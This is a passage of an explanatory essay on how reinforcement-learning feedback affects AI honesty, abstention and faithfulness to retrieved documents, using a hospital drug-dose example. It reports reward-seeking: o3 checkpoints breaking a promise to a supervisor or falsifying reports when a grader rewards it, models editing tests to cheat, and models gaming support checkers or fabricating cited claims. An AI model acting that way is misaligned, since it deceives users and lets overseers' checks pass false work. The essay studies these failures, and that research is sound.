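Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed little over the run. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but weak or uncertain on some other tasks.

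The same method gives a more worrying result for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. This is how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
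|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap between the two columns grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty was enough to make it mostly honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

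Similar behaviour appeared without any special documents. In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To validate their method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

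The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it concerns versions without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. Automated checks, rather than human labelers, did most of the grading in that run, so the result is better evidence about reinforcement learning in general than about training on human preferences. It is also uncertain how well fine-tuning on invented documents will work on models that can recognise planted information.

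If reward-seeking is common, it weakens the tests a developer would use to detect it. A hospital might find that its assistant gives the leaflet's dose every time an evaluator checks. The assistant may have learned to report the right dose, or it may give that dose because a checker seems to be present. Training against the failures that show up may not distinguish these cases either, since a reward-seeking model can improve its score by learning more accurately what is being checked.

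## Can feedback teach a model to admit what it does not know?

Without the leaflet, the hospital's assistant has to answer the nurse from memory. If it didn't learn the dose in pretraining, the best reply is C, "I cannot tell". Feedback can teach a model to give that reply at roughly the right times, but only if the reward ranks that reply above a wrong answer, which the most common rewards don't do.

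### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to pretraining. Spelling and addition follow patterns, so a model can get cases right that it never saw. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text leaves out someone's birthday, the model can't infer it from the rest. The dose of an obscure drug is nearly as hard to infer, although related drugs may give a hint.

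They estimate how many such gaps a model will have using an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, then about a fifth of the next sightings will be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, roughly 20% of questions about birthdays will be about ones the text never gave. The model will still answer with a date, because the text nearly always follows "was born on" with one, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365.

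Their theorem sets a floor under a base model's error rate on facts of this kind:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are facts seen only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2 and N = 100 million, the floor is about 18%, minus δ. The term δ is the difference between how often the model's output and real text contain statements to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. Pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

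A model's error rate can fall below the floor if δ grows. A program that looked up answers in a table and wrote "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would model ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, so later training could in principle remove it.

### What a wrong answer should cost

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that training after pretraining often fails to teach models to admit what they don't know because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a scale from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score an honest "I don't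 know" lower than a fair answer with invented details. During training, a checker that gives a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else creates the same incentive to guess, as do labelers who prefer definite answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

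p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but that is the penalty for a target of two thirds.) If the assistant is 60% sure of a dose, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and even the 60% answer is worth giving.

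The same calculation works for any reward. If a right answer earns c, abstention a and a wrong answer w, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is above (a − w)/(c − w). We can use this formula to work out the confidence needed to favor answering under each of the training methods described later.

All of this assumes that a model has a usable estimate of p. If it is wrongly 95% sure of a dose, it will state the dose under any of these targets.

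### What preference training did to confidence

A base model can estimate fairly well how likely an answer is to be right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included two plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, comparing the probabilities the model gave to options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards.

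A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the base model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and each is right that often. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but if it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. This improves accuracy, but the model's probabilities no longer reflect how likely it is to be right.

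Preference training could also make the answers themselves less accurate. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by about 25% on average across the models and both training methods, PPO and DPO. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, before any preference training. InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA had nearly doubled, but its labelers had instructions about truthfulness, while Li and colleagues used general-purpose comparisons.

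These results come from outdated models, but newer ones still guess a lot. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of OpenAI's 2025 models on four sets of factual questions. On average, o3 answered 66.7% correctly and 32.7% wrongly, and abstained on only 0.6%. GPT-5 answered 65.1% correctly and 28.3% wrongly, and abstained on 6.6%. GPT-5 was right slightly less often than o3, so its lower rate of wrong answers came entirely from abstaining more often.

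A model that never abstains may still carry information about what it knows. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers to each question and labelled the question known or unknown according to how consistent and correct the answers were. A simple classifier that read the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, usually predicted the label with more than 85% accuracy. The test was easier than real use because it left out questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Still, the result suggests that training a model to abstain can use information the model already has.

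### Reasoning and hallucination

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them largely with checker rewards. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared several with ordinary models on three tests. These are the percentages of truthful or correct answers:

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
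| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's reasoning | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary model, but OpenAI's reasoning model did better than its ordinary one, so reasoning does not necessarily increase hallucination. The collapse of the small Qwen model is also weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because that model learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. HaluEval asks a model to choose between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 11.6% probably reflects some other failure as well, such as not giving a clear verdict.

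Li and Ng offer three explanations, all of which assume a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. First, when the model is rarely right, most samples produce no learning signal and a few produce a large one. If the model is right with probability p, the noise relative to the average signal is √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when p is 1%. Second, the model has to keep trying varied answers, many of them false, to find one that is rewarded. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero, so nothing pushes it away from that answer. These arguments explain fairly well why such training may leave errors in place, but less well why it would add new ones.

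They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to wrong steps in its reasoning. Their remedy, FSPO, scores every sentence of the reasoning. A small checking model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and gives 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It also changes which tokens the training encourages, so that contradicted sentences become less likely even in answers that scored above their group's average, and supported sentences become more likely even in answers that scored below it.

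After this training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and the model also became much better at mathematics. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller benefits when they trained Qwen3-4B's base model with ordinary GRPO and with FSPO. The model scored 48.0% on HaluEval before training, 51.1% after ordinary GRPO and 54.3% after FSPO. On TruthfulQA, FSPO did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO.

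Hu and colleagues also showed that many errors in reasoning don't come from missing knowledge. They gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models and had a much larger model find the faulty step in each wrong solution. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question. In nearly 70% of these cases, the small model got the fact right when asked about it alone. Similarly, the assistant might state a drug's dose correctly but write a different figure halfway through a calculation for a child. Teaching it to abstain would not be the right way to fix that error.

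One method compares each step with the model's other attempts at the same problem, giving more weight to attempts that reached the right answer. It then shifts credit towards the steps that agree with those attempts. This requires no reference documents, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Rewards for abstention

When the model really lacks the fact, the reward has to make "I don't know" worth writing. Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, or RLKF, does so through a reward model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, sampled several answers to each question and built one comparison from them:

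- If every answer was right, a right answer beats a refusal.
- If some were right, a right answer beats a wrong one.
- If none were right, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

For questions without an answer key, they checked how often the model's sampled answers agreed and preferred a refusal if no single answer made up more than about half of the samples. They trained the reward model first on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, then on these comparisons involving refusals, and used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

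Before it saw the new comparisons, the reward model showed how badly ordinary preferences serve reply C. On school mathematics problems that Llama couldn't solve, it scored a refusal above a wrong answer only 27% of the time. The extra training raised that to 65%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama with no special prompt gave 58.9% right answers and 38.8% wrong ones. RLHF with the helpfulness reward changed these to 51.7% and 36.7%, and RLKF to 50.1% and 18.1%. So RLKF halved the wrong answers and gave up about nine points of accuracy. (Liang and colleagues gave the name RLKF to a similar method that adds their classifier to the labelling.)

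*TruthRL* uses GRPO without a reward model, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. GRPO makes abstention more likely when a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it contains fewer.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it from memory on the four sets of questions. Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. A right-or-wrong reward raised right answers to 36.7% but also raised wrong ones to 63.3%. RLHF with a general reward did worst, with 20.7% right and 57.8% wrong. A separate test with search results showed that a developer can control how cautious the model becomes by changing the reward for abstention. At rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5,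 which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, the model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that fixed rewards of this kind made models too cautious. Their reward depends on the group of answers sampled for each question. If at least one is right, right answers get +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this rule and the other half give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages the model to try. In the second stage, every question uses the group rule, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

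A single correct answer is enough for a question to count as known. With groups of eight, a question that the model gets right one time in ten will count as known 57% of the time, and the reward then penalizes abstention as heavily as a wrong answer. KARL should therefore answer more often than TruthRL and also be wrong more often. Gao and colleagues found both when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to the results.

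| | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| RLKF | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | −11.9 | −93.1 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL scores higher than TruthRL if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, but TruthRL scores higher if a wrong answer loses three times as many. Under the second rule, a model that refused every question would score 0, and only TruthRL beats that, by very little. On Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL answered just 11.9% of questions correctly and KARL 26.3%, but 70% of the answers TruthRL gave were right, compared with 52% of KARL's. Gao and colleagues rank KARL above TruthRL on a reliability score that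 combines accuracy with the rate of wrong answers, but a hospital might well prefer TruthRL.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. Their method, AWA-RL, trains agents that search Wikipedia, so it doesn't test memory alone, but the same reward could be used for models that answer from memory. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Abstaining earns 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an earlier version of the model got that question right, and γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.10 when p is 60% and 0.45 when p is 5%. Answering has the higher expected reward when p is above about 25%, compared with 50% when γ = 1. The reward for abstaining also falls if the model abstains more than expected across a batch of questions, and rises if it abstains less.

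With γ = 0.2, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, and wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%. The courage factor gave fairly smooth control, with higher values increasing abstention and lowering accuracy.

### Refusing everything

Each of these methods can produce a model that answers "I don't know" to nearly every question. Zhang and colleagues reported the clearest case. When they trained an agent without first showing it examples of good searches, and gave it a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. By the threshold formula, a reward of 0.05 should lead a model to abstain only when it is less than 5% sure. The same training with no reward for abstention reached 49% accuracy.

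GRPO's normalization explains much of this. The method takes the difference between each sample's reward and the group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four abstentions rewarded 0.05 and four wrong answers rewarded 0, each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1, as if the gap had been a full point. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each such group pushes the model strongly towards abstention.

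When Gao and colleagues trained a model with TruthRL's reward and batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question, which they call the abstention trap. Every sample in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Their first stage avoids the trap because it includes a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, which scores wrong answers and abstentions the same. But when they used only that reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining completely, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back because the model no longer sampled any abstentions.

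A poor checker can have the same effect as a poor reward. When Wei and colleagues used a simple set of rules instead of an AI model to judge answers, their model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, and abstaining makes sense when nearly every answer counts as wrong.

### Where people still come in

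RLKF is the only one of the four methods that uses human preferences in its reward. Its reward model first learns from human comparisons of how helpful answers are. The other three methods use an AI judge instead of human labelers to check each answer against an answer key. People still wrote many of the questions and keys, and an error in a key would teach a model to abandon something it knew.

The developer also has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, whether through the penalty, the courage factor or the rule for what counts as known. None of these experiments surveyed users about this choice. A nurse who can easily ask a pharmacist may want the assistant to answer only when it is 95% sure, while one working alone at night might accept less certainty. Abstention also won't affect all patients equally. Zhang and colleagues warn that models know less about underrepresented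 groups and minority cultures, so people who ask about those subjects may get "not enough information" far more often.

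## Can feedback teach a model to keep to the documents it is given?

Feedback can make a model keep much closer to its documents, provided the reward depends on whether the documents support what the model writes. Rewarding only the final answer can have the opposite effect. In one medical experiment, it raised accuracy but nearly doubled the share of claims that no cited source supported.

The documents usually come from retrieval. When the nurse asks about a drug, a search program finds the passages in the hospital's leaflets that best match her question and adds them to the prompt. The prompt then contains the dose, so the model doesn't need to have learned it in pretraining.

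### Why a model can ignore the right passage

A passage in the prompt changes the model's next-token probabilities but doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a drug leaflet in the prompt gives a dose of 25 mg, but most of the pretraining text gave an older dose of 50 mg. After "The starting dose is", the leaflet makes "25" more likely and pretraining makes "50" more likely, so the model may output either.

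*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on conflicts between the documents a model is given and what it memorised, and reports that models often fall back on memory. Some of that research attributes this to competition between the parts of the network that store facts and the parts that copy from earlier text. Long prompts make the problem worse, because one relevant sentence among thousands can have little effect. A model can also answer from memory and then cite a passage on the same topic, so a citation doesn't prove that the model used the source.

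### Raters who could see the evidence

Labelers who compare two answers about a drug's dose without seeing its leaflet can't reliably reward the correct one. Two early projects addressed this by having the model show its evidence alongside its answer.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations with the title and domain of each page. When browsing ended, it wrote its answer from the question and what it had saved. People first used the same browser to answer questions, which gave the model about 6,000 demonstrations to imitate. Labelers then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each shown with its quotations. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

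The best version was a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers, and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Labelers preferred this best-of-64 version to the same model without selection 68% of the time, but preferred a version trained with PPO to that model only 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-64 selection added little.

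The second project was DeepMind's GopherCite. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) started from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Their system passed the user's question to Google Search and showed the model long extracts from the results. The model wrote an answer followed by a quotation. While it was quoting, a program restricted it to text that appeared in the source, so every quotation was verbatim.

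Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning that it made sense as a reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, using only raters who had agreed with them on 85% of a test set. Both the raters and the reward model were given the quotation but not the rest of the document.

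The table shows how often raters found answers both plausible and supported for factual questions from Natural Questions and requests for explanations from ELI5.

| | Natural Questions (%) | ELI5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

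For comparison, answers and evidence that people had prepared for Natural Questions scored 83.5%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points. Even so, training a reward model on human judgments clearly helped, mostly because the system could use it to select among many answers. The system could also use the reward model's scores to decide when to withhold an answer. When it replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions whose answers scored lowest, more than 90% of the remaining answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported.

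Both projects found that a quotation can support an answer that isn't true. GopherCite did no better than earlier models on TruthfulQA. Menick and colleagues explain that the raters' idea of support doesn't distinguish well between what a document contains and what is true. For example, a web page about superstitions can support the claim that a broken mirror brings bad luck.

WebGPT did outperform GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, giving true answers 75% of the time, though people still did better. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite, by contrast, used whatever pages Google returned. WebGPT still sometimes relied on bad sources. Asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

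Nakano and colleagues also warn that their training method rewards quotations that labelers find convincing, even if those quotations are an unfair selection of the evidence. The citations also make the answers look more authoritative, which may lead readers to trust them too much.

### From whole answers to single claims

A preference between two whole answers doesn't show which sentence made the difference. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse to start at 25 mg, give the tablet with food, avoid alcohol and avoid grapefruit juice, and the leaflet supports all but the last. A checker that tests each claim separately finds support for three of the four and can give a reward of 0.75. It can also flag the grapefruit claim so that training makes that claim less likely.

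A model can easily raise the supported share in unhelpful ways. A reply that gives only the dose scores 1.0. A reply that keeps the grapefruit warning but adds four trivial facts from the leaflet, such as the colour of the tablets, scores seven out of eight, or 0.875. A sensible reward must therefore also measure how useful the claims are.

A method called RLFH does this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, trained it as follows:

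1. The model answers a question from memory.
2. The same model splits its answer into sentences, and each sentence into statements that contain a single fact.
3. For each statement, a search finds relevant passages in Wikipedia. The model compares the statement with them and labels it correct, wrong or vague, with separate labels for correct and wrong statements that the answer had hedged.
4. The model grades how useful each statement is as a reply to the question, from 1 to 5.
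5. A program turns the labels into rewards, attaches the reward for truth to the token where each statement ends, and attaches the reward for usefulness to each sentence.
6. PPO updates the model using these rewards.

For one of the two models trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B, a correct statement scores 0.45, a vague one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7. The program multiplies each score by a usefulness weight, which is 1 for a statement graded 4. An answer with three correct statements and one wrong one, all graded 4, gets 3 × 0.45 − 1.7 = −0.35 for truth, although 75% of its statements are correct.

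Under this reward alone, the model would gain by making a statement only when it was at least 79% sure (1.7/2.15). The reward for usefulness lowers that threshold. This reward is 1.2·log(1 + G) for a sentence whose statements have a total usefulness weight of G, as long as G is above −0.9. A sentence with one statement graded 4 earns about 0.83 for usefulness whether or not the statement is true, which lowers the threshold to about 40%. A second such statement in the same sentence adds only 0.49, so its threshold is about 56%. Together, the two rewards determine how much the model guesses, as the penalties for wrong answers do in the abstention experiments.

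The test score was the share of an answer's statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over two sets of questions and a set of requests for biographies. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the statements.

| Reward given for | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| The whole answer | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Each sentence | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Each statement | 68.6 | 66.8 |

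Finer rewards worked better for both models, but the gains were modest and came partly from the models answering more cautiously. In Qwen2.5 7B's biographies, wrong statements per answer fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but correct statements also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%.

RLFH uses the Wikipedia passages only to judge answers. The model being trained does not have them when it writes, so the experiment measures factuality. To train for faithfulness, a developer would put the leaflet in the prompt and check each statement against it.

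### A separate model as the checker

EvidenceRL trains for faithfulness. Tamo and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In the first, the model reads an intensive-care patient's notes, lists five possible heart diagnoses, and gives its reasoning. In the second, it answers multiple-choice questions from the American bar examination with a relevant legal passage available.

The checker is a small frozen model that estimates how likely a passage is to imply a statement and how likely it is to contradict it. The score is the first probability minus the second, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Patient notes are long, so the method compares the reasoning with one section at a time, such as the physical examination or a scan report, together with the patient's main complaint and history. It then keeps the score furthest from zero. If the reasoning scores 0.9 against the examination and −0.8 against the scan,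 the method keeps 0.9, and the contradiction has no effect on the reward.

GRPO trains the model on a total reward of 1 for valid formatting, up to 1 for correctness and up to 2 for support. A wrong answer with completely supported reasoning therefore earns 3, more than the 2 for a right answer with completely contradicted reasoning.

The table compares methods on 1,000 cardiac cases. The first column in each pair gives an F1 score for the top three diagnoses, which rewards finding the right diagnoses and leaving out wrong ones. The second gives the share of correct diagnoses that the evidence clearly supports, according to the checker.

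| | Llama 3.2 3B: F1 | Supported (%) | Gemma 3 27B: F1 | Supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.0 | 72.5 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1 | 67.0 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| DPO on pairs chosen for support | 38.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 77.7 |
| EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 87.5 | 54.9 | 69.0 |

EvidenceRL gave the best F1 score for both models. For the larger one, however, DPO trained only on comparisons of support produced better-supported diagnoses with nearly the same F1. Supervised fine-tuning on example diagnoses made both models' reasoning less well supported.

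Training changed the reasons that Llama 3.1 8B gave for its answers on the bar examination much more than the answers themselves. The share of questions it answered correctly with support from the evidence rose from 18.8% to 41.0%. Right answers with contradicted reasoning, which Tamo and colleagues call lucky guesses, fell from 12.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error for a test with 173 questions.

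The same checker had supplied both the reward and the score, so Tamo and colleagues repeated the medical evaluation with a different one. Every model they had trained still improved, but by less. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose by 1 to 16 points, compared with almost 30 points for Llama 3.2 3B under the original checker. They suggest that the second checker did worse because it had no biomedical training. Alternatively, the models may have partly learned to produce answers that the first checker scored highly.

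### When only the final answer counts

Tamo and colleagues also trained models without the reward for support, keeping only the rewards for correctness and formatting. The average support score still rose, from 45 to 56 for Llama 3.2 3B on a scale from −100 to 100. With the support reward, it reached 77. Rewarding right answers might therefore be a reasonable, if weaker, way to teach a model to use its evidence.

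Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. Before answering, the model writes a summary of the evidence in which each claim should cite a numbered search result. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 38,000 examples filtered for correct answers and supported claims. They then ran GRPO in two ways, once with a reward for the right answer alone and once with a reward that also covered whether claims were supported and how good the searches were.

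Accuracy in the table is an average over four medical tests. For the evidence score, physicians listed the claims a good summary should contain for each of 800 questions, and GPT-5.5 measured how well the model's claims matched the list. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its citations supports it.

| | Accuracy (%) | Evidence score | Fabricated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
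| Qwen2.5-7B with plain retrieval | 59.4 | 62.5 | 17.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.6 | 65.1 | 16.5 |
| Reward for the right answer only | 74.6 | 58.7 | 31.8 |
| Reward for answer and support | 75.1 | 82.6 | 4.7 |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by five points but lowered the evidence score below that of the untrained model with plain retrieval. The same thing happened with a model twice the size, where fabricated claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

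An overall quality score would have hidden the drop in factual support. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers on five qualities. During answer-only training, the grade for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5, but the average of the five grades rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved.

To test whether the models used what they retrieved, the researchers replaced each search result with one for an unrelated question. The model trained only on answers lost 5 points of accuracy, while the one trained on answers and support lost 17. The first model still ran searches and cited results, but its answers depended on them very little.

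One of their examples shows how a correct answer can hide an error. The question was which treatment to start for a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had survived a heart attack two years earlier. Both models correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The model trained only on answers added, without a citation, that empagliflozin's drug class had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The other model had retrieved a summary of the trial and reported the figure correctly.

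The difference between the two studies may come from their questions. A model could have memorised the answers to many medical exam questions, so searching adds little to its reward. A patient's diagnosis depends on notes the model has never seen, so it can't score well without reading them. If this is right, answer-only training is most dangerous where the model already knows a lot. The studies also measured support differently, so this explanation is a guess until someone tests both kinds of question with the same method.

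### Making support a condition

MedAgent-R1's full reward withholds credit for a correct answer unless its evidence passes a test. A frozen checker estimates how strongly the cited results support each claim, from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support reward is the average score. If any claim falls short, the support reward is −0.5 and the answer earns nothing for being correct. The total is

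correct answer (1 or 0, and 0 if any claim fails) + 0.5 × support reward

plus smaller terms that favour relevant searches and fewer of them.

If the four claims in a correct answer score 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.78, but the last claim fails, so the answer's reward is −0.25 before the smaller terms. If all four claims scored 0.9, the reward would be 1.45. A wrong answer with four claims scoring 0.9 would get 0.45, more than the correct answer with one unsupported claim. Averaging alone, as in the three-out-of-four example, would let supported claims make up for an invented one.

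When Chen and colleagues removed the condition but kept the support reward as a bonus, fabricated claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. With neither the condition nor the bonus, they rose to 28.5%. Accuracy changed by no more than half a point in both cases, so in this experiment the condition reduced accuracy little, if at all.

### Confidence in answers from retrieved text

Passages can also make a model overconfident. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, gave models five Wikipedia passages per question and measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, but a fixed penalty punishes these no more than low-confidence mistakes.

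CalibraRL adjusts the reward using confidence. With c for confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2y − 1 − 0.5·(c − y)²

A wrong answer gets a reward of −1.45 at 95% confidence and −1.08 at 40%. A right answer gets about 1.00 at 95% confidence and 0.82 at 40%. The reward for abstaining rises when most of the other answers sampled for the same question are wrong.

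The researchers compared this with TruthRL's fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, using the same passages. Of the questions the models answered, the share they got right, averaged over three sets of questions, rose from 64.6% to 68.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 60.3% to 65.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30.8% smaller than before training, but it remained large on questions that require combining several documents, at about 34 percentage points for both models.

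CalibraRL's higher precision came partly from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that Llama 3 8B answered 39% of questions after CalibraRL and got 27% of all questions right, compared with 53% answered and 34% right after TruthRL. Averaged over the three datasets, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was the same for both methods with Llama, but about five points higher for CalibraRL with Qwen.

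CalibraRL also has the weakness that MedAgent-R1 exposed. Its reward checks answers against an answer key, not against the passages, so a model that ignores the passages and answers correctly from memory earns full credit. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the passages supported the answers.

### Gaming the support checker

A support checker is a learned approximation, like a reward model, and a model can learn to exploit its mistakes during training. On a sample of 200 human-labelled pairs, MedAgent-R1's checker caught 84.2% of unsupported claims, so an answer with a single invented claim would pass about 16% of the time. If all eight answers in a GRPO group contained one such claim and the checker's errors were independent, at least one would pass in about three groups out of four, and training would make that answer more likely.

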